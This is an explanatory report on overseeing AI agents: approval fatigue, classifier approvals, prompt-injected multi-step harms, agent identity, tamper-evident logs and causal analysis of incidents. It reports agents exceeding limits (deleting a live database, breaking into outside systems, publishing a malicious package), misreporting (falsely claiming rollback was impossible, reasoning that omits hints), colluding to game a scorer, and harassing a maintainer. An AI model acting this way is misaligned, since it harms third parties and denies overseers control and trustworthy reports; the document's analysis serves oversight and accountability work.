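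Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment made for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

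The testers would also have added little to the classifier, since by the published counts they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and an engineer guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although boredom with artificial work may have contributed.

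*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code that script contains.

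Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. People may therefore approve an action repeatedly because they are tired or rushed, and a product that turns past approvals into standing permissions could keep allowing actions they never properly reviewed.

Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that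 went beyond the task. Members of the last group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The group that set its own rules did worst. It blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who approved everything one by one and 54 per cent for those with the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent for people who had to approve everything.

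Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The task had not requested this call, but many people would welcome it. Without that action, the approval rates are 61 and 32 per cent, so the gap remains. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive, but this cannot explain the lower share blocked overall. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

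The agent's own advice can also sway an expert. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of several decisions. On the analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Asked later to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not an error, since both options were reasonable, and the analysts were not answering permission prompts. But the result is a reason to keep the agent's case for an action off the approval screen, or at least to show the facts separately.

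### Harm that builds up over several steps

Even a careful reviewer can miss a harm that no single step reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the permission request doesn't indicate what the file contains.

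Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make twelve decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the call reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. When the last version joined the same facts into a statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, people approved 24 per cent.

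The evidence that the extra information helps is stronger than the evidence that rearranging it helps. After adjustment, the consequence statement lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of thirty harmful requests with either version. A typical decision with the statement still took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. At that pace, the reviewer in Darapaneni and colleagues' lending example would need about two and three-quarter hours for three hundred proposals, and might still approve a quarter of the harmful ones.

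Software can do part of this work by tracking which files came from which data. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor on two small models, with 120 attacked runs each. When the monitor could block actions, the number of runs in which the model did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The monitor depends on complete records, and when some were missing, it caught 64 per cent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86 per cent. The attestation model has no such memory unless a company adds it, and Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each pass its checks.

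### Letting software approve

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic has the classifier make most approval decisions. Its engineering article describes a design in which the agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without approval. For riskier actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks a person. The list of behaviours to block includes searching for other credentials after a login error, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

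The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users were not assigned to these modes at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers.

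The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiments if such reviews are rare and the reviewer can see what the change would do and has time to read the request. Someone who has just approved fifty routine commands may not review the next one carefully.

In its February study, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene instead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells agents that are more useful when they run uninterrupted. The results from Yan and from the 1,053 testers nevertheless support its objection to universal approval, though they don't show that monitoring is enough. Data & Society's *The Oversight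 Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, treats monitoring, later auditing and setting limits before the work starts as separate and necessary practices. For an irreversible action, the limits matter most, since someone watching the PocketOS agent could hardly have stopped the deletion.

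## Linking actions to a responsible party and keeping the evidence

A bank can apply an agent's spending cap only if it can tell which agent is asking to pay. If a control fails, anyone harmed has to find someone who can stop the agent and repair the damage. Both depend on identifying the agent and the party responsible for it.

### Crabby Rathbun and matplotlib

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun used the code-sharing site GitHub to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) described the proposal on his blog as clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that named Shambaugh and accused him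 of prejudice.

The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article with invented quotations from Shambaugh. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

Shambaugh knew the account's name and could read its blog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an agent on their own computer, but none of this revealed who operated it. Days later nobody had claimed the agent, and Shambaugh wrote of "zero traceability". He asked readers for statistics on when the account was active, which might show whether it worked through the night without a person but couldn't identify its operator.

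The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, this person called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator denied having ordered the post or read it before publication.

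The operator is the only source for all of this. Shambaugh still didn't know the operator's name and had no explanation of why the agent kept running for six days after the post. GitHub and the model providers may well have had the operator's email address or payment details, but a volunteer maintainer cannot look those up.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, because agents make targeted harassment easy either way. That seems right about the danger to victims, but whether a person ordered it matters more when judging the operator, since ordering an attack is worse than leaving an agent unattended. The most immediate use of a name, or even a working contact address, is to reach the operator before anyone judges fault. With either, someone could have asked for the agent to be switched off on the first day.

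### From a person to one running agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name.

An action has to be linked to an agent instance, meaning the model and its surrounding software as they run for one user, with their own history, memory and tools. The model's name is not enough, because thousands of people may be running the same model for different purposes.

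The furniture maker's paying agent from the earlier examples, which is limited to £500 a payment and £2,000 a day, could go through the procedure as follows.

1. An identity service authenticates the company from its registration documents and the finance manager from a secure login.
2. The manager starts the agent. The service gives this instance its own identifier and a secret cryptographic key, and records that it runs on the manager's behalf. The instance signs its requests with the key.
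3. The service issues a token that lets this instance pay registered suppliers within the two caps until six o'clock.
4. The agent starts a helper to settle one timber invoice for £320. The helper gets its own identifier and a token that covers this supplier and this amount for ten minutes.
5. The bank checks the helper's signature and traces its authority through the agent to the manager. It refuses the payment if a link is missing, or if a token has expired or the company has cancelled it.

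If A stands for the set of actions that each party may take, the rule for delegation is:

A(helper) ⊆ A(agent) ⊆ A(manager)

Each set lies inside the one to its right, so nobody can pass on authority they don't have. But the rule does not limit what several helpers can do together. If the agent starts ten helpers and lets each spend £500, every token is narrower than the agent's own, but together they permit £5,000 in a day. The bank therefore has to count every helper's payments towards the agent's £2,000 limit.

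Much of the technology already exists. OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, can issue the tokens. But an ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who holds it, as the token at PocketOS did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, recommends short-lived, narrow tokens and points to a method that ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief can't use the token without the key. Payment companies are working on a related safeguard, a signed mandate that specifies what an agent may buy.

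Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token belongs to a single service, so it can't link an agent's actions on two platforms or link a helper to the agent that created it. They propose agent IDs to fill this gap. At a minimum, an agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent. It can also carry the bound identity, along with certificates, which are claims about the agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has allowed.

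A certificate's reliability depends on how well the certifier checks its claims. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Claims about an agent's future behaviour are particularly hard to verify. For example, it is easier to check that an agent can't access a payment tool than that it will never misuse the tool.

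If GitHub had required such an ID, it could have passed Shambaugh's complaint to the operator, or suspended that one agent, without revealing the operator's name. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs are of little use until other parties recognise them. IDs are also a security risk, since an attacker can steal one or use it to pick out agents worth attacking.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet published a practical guide to any of this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project that would show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper consists largely of questions, including how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's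 actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny either.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a talk on what NIST learned from them. The announcement describes the project as "planned". NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and invites more on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the paper used "AI". NIST has also published final guidelines (2026) on protecting access tokens from misuse and a second article on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

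Companies seem to agree on the broad approach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises replies to a separate NIST request about agent security. Firms including Okta and Cloudflare wanted agents to have unique credentials, narrow authority and very fast revocation. They thought NIST's existing identity guidelines were a sound but incomplete basis. Some of the firms have a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names.

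The government has the same gap in its own systems. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that US agencies had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity.

The planned project would not have helped Shambaugh. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents that companies run on systems they control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to begin, because a company can require its own agents to carry credentials, but victims will find outside agents the hardest to trace.

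### What an action record must hold

Identification links an agent to a person. Linking that person to a particular payment or deletion also requires a record of the action. The table lists what the record should contain, using the helper's timber payment as an example.

| Question | What to store | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The instance, the agent that started it, and the versions of the model and software | Helper 3 of paying agent 41, with both versions |
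| What did it do? | The exact tool call, the system that received it and the time | Pay £320 to the timber supplier's registered account, 14:02 |
| On whose authority? | The person or company at the top of the chain, every token with its limits, and any approval with what the approver saw | The finance manager, through two tokens; no approval needed |
| With what input? | The instructions, files, web pages and earlier tool results that the agent received | The manager's instruction, the invoice and the supplier register |
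| With what effect? | The receiving system's reply, and the state before and after | The bank's receipt; the invoice changes from unpaid to paid |

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a similar minimum record, covering each change in the agent's status, its actions, its decisions, its referrals to people, and what those people did. They would also record the agent's goal, permissions and settings before it starts, so an investigator can compare its actions with its permissions. They illustrate the scheme with an email agent but do not test it.

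Darapaneni and colleagues extend the record back to the source data and forward to the effect and any new data it produces, with one entry for every handoff between agents. Without the handoff entries, an investigator might find the payment a helper agent made but not the agent that requested it.

The record of an action's effect should come from the system that received the request. An agent may report a payment as complete when the bank has refused it, or as failed when the payment went through but the reply was lost. In the second case, the agent may try again and pay twice. Writing one log entry before the call and another after the reply helps, because a first entry without a second marks an action whose result somebody must check.

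Cheng and colleagues also propose storing "reasoning traces", the text a model produces while working towards an action. In their example log, one entry contains a model's judgement that the condition for asking a person had been met, with its stated reason. Such text can help an investigator find the cause of a harm, but the log should label it as the model's own text and keep it separate from the record of what happened.

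### A log that reveals tampering

A company that keeps its own log could change it after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same text always produces the same fingerprint. In the chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry E and the previous fingerprint H:

H₁ = h(0, E₁), H₂ = h(H₁, E₂), H₃ = h(H₂, E₃)

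For example, a toy function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the payment amount and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the log holds three payments, and someone later changes the second from £450 to £45.

| Entry | Original payment | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | £450 | 31 × 120 + 450 = 4,170 | 170 | 765 |
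| 3 | £80 | 31 × 170 + 80 = 5,350 | 350 | 795 |

An auditor who recorded the last fingerprint, 350, recomputes the chain, gets 795 and knows the log has changed. The toy function is easy to fool, since changing the third payment to £635 brings the last fingerprint back to 350. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

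The auditor's copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, and the chain will still be consistent. They can also cut off the newest entries. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider often, because the chain protects only the entries made before the last fingerprint sent.

Even then, the chain proves only that the entries have not changed since that moment, not that they were true when the software wrote them. If the agent's software recorded £45 for a payment of £450, the chain will preserve the false figure. An unrecorded action also leaves no gap in the chain. The furniture maker can catch both problems by comparing its log with the bank's statement, which the agent can't write to.

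The chain also cannot show that the right party was using a credential. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies describes how a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the log.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, so it can't replace records. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

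The agent was wrong about a fact that Replit's own systems could have settled. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned recoverable data or started rebuilding the database by hand. An agent can report on backups reliably only if it has checked them, and even then the evidence is the backup system's reply. An agent's claim that recovery is impossible needs checking, as does a claim that recovery has succeeded.

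Explanations of why an agent acted are harder to verify than statements about backups. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got its correct answer, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which was plausible but was not the method it had used.

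The reasoning that a model writes before it acts can leave out what influenced the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

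In a second experiment, they trained models in settings where an illegitimate shortcut earned a high score. The models took the shortcut on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These are older models, and a model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without needing to write about it. Written reasoning may reveal more on harder tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their intentions when they needed the written steps to solve the problem. An investigator should therefore read the reasoning for leads. If it mentions a forged invoice, for example, the investigator can look for the invoice among the inputs. Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is only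 weak evidence that nothing suspicious influenced the agent.

### Objections to identifying and recording

Linking agents to people reduces the anonymity that protects whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. This partly answers the objection, but they don't say who should be able to request a name or on what grounds. The intermediary would also be an attractive target for thieves.

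The records also raise a privacy problem, because an agent's inputs may include medical letters or private messages. A company can keep these inputs in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date, and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a letter and still verify the chain. A fingerprint of a very short text gives little protection, though, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of a few thousand diagnoses and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint prevents this.

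Actions are harder to attribute when people run agents on their own computers. NIST warns that an agent working from a person's local account can impersonate that person, and that companies struggle to keep a central register of such agents. An employer can require that agents run in an isolated environment with their own credentials, but nobody could require this of Rathbun's operator. The operator did use an isolated machine with separate accounts, but did so to keep personal data from leaking.

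The platform that receives the action has more power here because it can refuse requests that lack an ID. But if only agents need IDs, the platform must be able to tell them from people, which NIST says companies may be unable to do, especially when a user has shared a password with the agent. Requiring IDs from everyone would cover Rathbun but also end anonymous contributions by humans. A platform could preserve some anonymity by requiring IDs only for actions with serious consequences, such as moving money, but an agent like Rathbun could then probably still publish a blog post anonymously.

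Many companies let several programs share one service account, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The log then shows that the account deleted a file but not which program used it. Giving each program its own identity would fix this but create many more credentials to manage. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) put the ratio of machine identities to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1 in *Who Governs the Machine?*, counting ordinary scripts and access tokens as well as agents. They recommend granting access for a single task and withdrawing it automatically afterwards, which at least stops unused credentials from piling up. Where an old system supports only one account, a company can put a gateway in front of it that keeps the password and records which agent made each request before passing it on.

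Model developers receive a stream of separate requests and often can't tell which belong to the same task. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic therefore had to analyse its API customers' tool calls one at a time. A deployer can solve this by attaching the same session identifier to every request, but an operator with something to hide will leave it out or, like Rathbun's operator, divide the work among several providers. So the developer's records can't replace those of the deployer and the receiving system, which show the action itself.

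Finally, a detailed record can become evidence against the company that keeps it. A log showing that a manager approved a harmful payment in two seconds is useful to whoever sues, so the company's lawyers may advise it to record less. But a log can also clear the company if it shows, for example, that the supplier's own system altered the account number. Courts in many countries can also penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable. Those penalties do little to make companies create records in the first place, which is one reason some laws now require logs for certain AI systems. When one side has no records, the other side's become more valuable. Even if PocketOS had kept no log, Railway would still have known which token sent the delete command, and when.

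## Finding what caused the harm

Good records can establish that a certain token sent a delete command at a certain time. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. The work has four steps:

1. Fix the timeline. Put every action and reply in order on one clock. Where two records disagree about an action's effect, prefer the one kept by the system that received it.
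2. List the candidate causes: the model, its instructions, hostile text it read, its permissions, the tool it called, and any safeguard that was missing or switched off.
3. Ask what would have happened without each candidate. If the agent's inputs survive, run it again with that one thing changed.
4. State how certain each answer is, and which candidates nobody could test.

The timeline should begin well before the damage. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident goes back to 8 May. It records that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An investigator who started with the break-in would never have considered that advice as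 a possible cause.

### When either of two causes would have been enough

The third step is to apply the legal "but-for" test, under which something caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Several things can pass the test, as each of the missing safeguards at PocketOS probably does.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own to cause the harm. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database. Two employees had each left a credential where the agent could read it, and either credential allowed deletions. The database also had no confirmation step. If it had, the person asked to confirm the deletion would have refused.

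| What changes | First credential exposed | Second credential exposed | Confirmation missing | Database deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the first credential | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the second credential | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove both credentials | No | No | Yes | No |
| Add the confirmation step | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Removing either exposed credential alone would not have prevented the loss, because the agent could have used the other. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that neither credential caused the loss.

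Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of causation that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and that deals with such cases. The investigator first writes an equation for how the harm depends on other facts. Here it is:

H = M and (K₁ or K₂)

H is the deletion, M the missing confirmation step, and K₁ and K₂ the two exposed credentials. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

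- The fact and the harm both occurred.
- Under some arrangement of the other facts, which may differ from the real one, removing this fact removes the harm. Putting the fact back must bring the harm back, even when the investigator holds intermediate events as they really were.
- The fact includes nothing superfluous. "The first credential was exposed and it was Tuesday" is not a cause if the day made no difference.

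To test whether the first credential was a cause, the investigator supposes that the second was not exposed. Removing the first credential would then prevent the deletion, so it was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. Halpern compares the definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The test gives the same result here because the first credential and the missing confirmation were together enough for the deletion, and neither was enough alone.

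Causes can still differ in how much depended on them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on this one. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

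In the database example, the missing confirmation step has a degree of 1, because adding it would have prevented the deletion by itself. Each credential has a degree of 1/2, because removing it would have prevented the deletion only if the other were removed too. The three degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of the damages. They are more useful for deciding what to repair, since adding the confirmation step would have been enough, while removing only one credential would not.

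The figures also depend on which facts the investigator includes. Suppose the log shows that the agent made the deletion with the first credential and never touched the second. An equation that includes this fact gives the first credential a degree of 1 and the second a degree of 0. The employee who exposed the second credential was just as careless, but these degrees measure causation rather than fault.

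Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is a person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible. Suppose the engineer who left out the confirmation step thought there was a one-in-ten chance that an agent could reach the database. Her responsibility would be 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't, so her degree of blame would be 0.1. An engineer who never checked whether the agent could reach the database would also score low, so an investigator should probably also calculate blame from what the engineer ought to have known.

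### Anthropic's tests

Hugging Face was not the only outside company that models broke into during security tests in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. Its investigation is a useful example because the company published a diagnosis in July and revised it in September.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. An outside partner had built all four environments. They should have been sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The prompts incorrectly described the environments as having no internet access and did not specify which systems were in bounds.

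Anthropic's September assessment found that the models responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated and explained away later evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records.

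An internal research model lost contact with its target, decided that it was inside a replica of the internet, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. The model tried the command seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

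Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the July report, called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) This diagnosis relied on the models' written reasoning, which generally described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

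By then the company had the models' own accounts. It had also rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing one thing at a time, and run its safeguards on the recorded actions.

| Candidate cause | What Anthropic tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reminding Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope | It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came last, in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier, and in none without it |
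| Model | Putting other models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package | Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent, and Opus 5 every time |
| Tool | Giving the research model a command for ending a task it could no longer complete | It quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Missing safeguard | Running the classifier from Claude Code over the recorded actions | It would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and 7 per cent of the research model's |

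The open network was a but-for cause of all four incidents, and no rerun is needed to show this, because no model could have reached an outside system without it. It is less clear that the instructions were a but-for cause. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt that set out the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The September reruns give this some support, but the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. However, these reruns began after the model had already gone astray, and a clear limit at the start might have prevented that.

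### Did the false belief matter?

The July diagnosis depended on the idea that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. Anthropic tested this for Mythos 5 and found that the model could recognise signs of a real system but rarely did so during its own attack. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement that the evidence came from real systems.

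Anthropic then reran the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. Changing the stated belief therefore made little difference to the action. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 per cent of reruns.

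Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unmodified reruns, and in about 67 per cent when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to about 23 per cent when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct note from the operator.

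Such rates turn the but-for test into a probability. Out of 100 reruns without the notice, 69 made contact with the company. At most 23 of those would have done so with the notice, so the lack of one made the difference in at least 46 of the 69:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (69 − 23) ÷ 69 ≈ 0.67

Here p₁ is the rate without the notice and p₀ the rate with it. For the more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to get past a login, p₁ was about 21 per cent and p₀ about 2 per cent, which gives 0.9. This doesn't mean the company was at fault for having no notice, since Anthropic could have stated the limits itself.

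These figures describe reruns rather than the original event. Anthropic started each rerun partway through the event, with the model's earlier misbehaviour already in its context. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems. Other models graded many of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

The reruns also cast doubt on the one encouraging event, the research model's decision to stop. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken that decision as a sign that newer models respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Chance could also explain a single rerun that ends differently from the original, so an investigator needs enough reruns to compare rates.

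### The setup or the model

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. The shared partner and the open network support this view, but they don't rule out the models' behaviour as a cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. A sealed network would have prevented the harm in Anthropic's tests without changing how the model behaves when it has access.

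Halpern's refined definition helps explain why people disagree here. It considers what is normal, because people tend to name the unusual condition as the cause. Someone who runs security tests thinks it normal for a model to try everything, so they see the open network as the cause. Someone deciding whether to release the model takes internet access for granted and notices the model's recklessness instead. An investigation should report both causes, since they need different fixes.

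The reason Mythos 5 behaved this way is less certain. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training. Anthropic had left out some exercises that teach models to accept a legitimate obstacle, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. A comparison version trained with more of these exercises had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the behavior.

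### The break-in at Hugging Face

At OpenAI, the agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, not through a network left open by mistake. They also used this service as a message board, although they were supposed to be working separately. Confusion about what was real also seems to explain little. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway because they reasoned that it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test.

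OpenAI names three main conditions: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence of a link, but it isn't a but-for test. Agents may work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

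Another factor was that OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment with the product's software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

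The investigators disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, and The Decoder reported the same. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. If the agents had known this, they might have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone.

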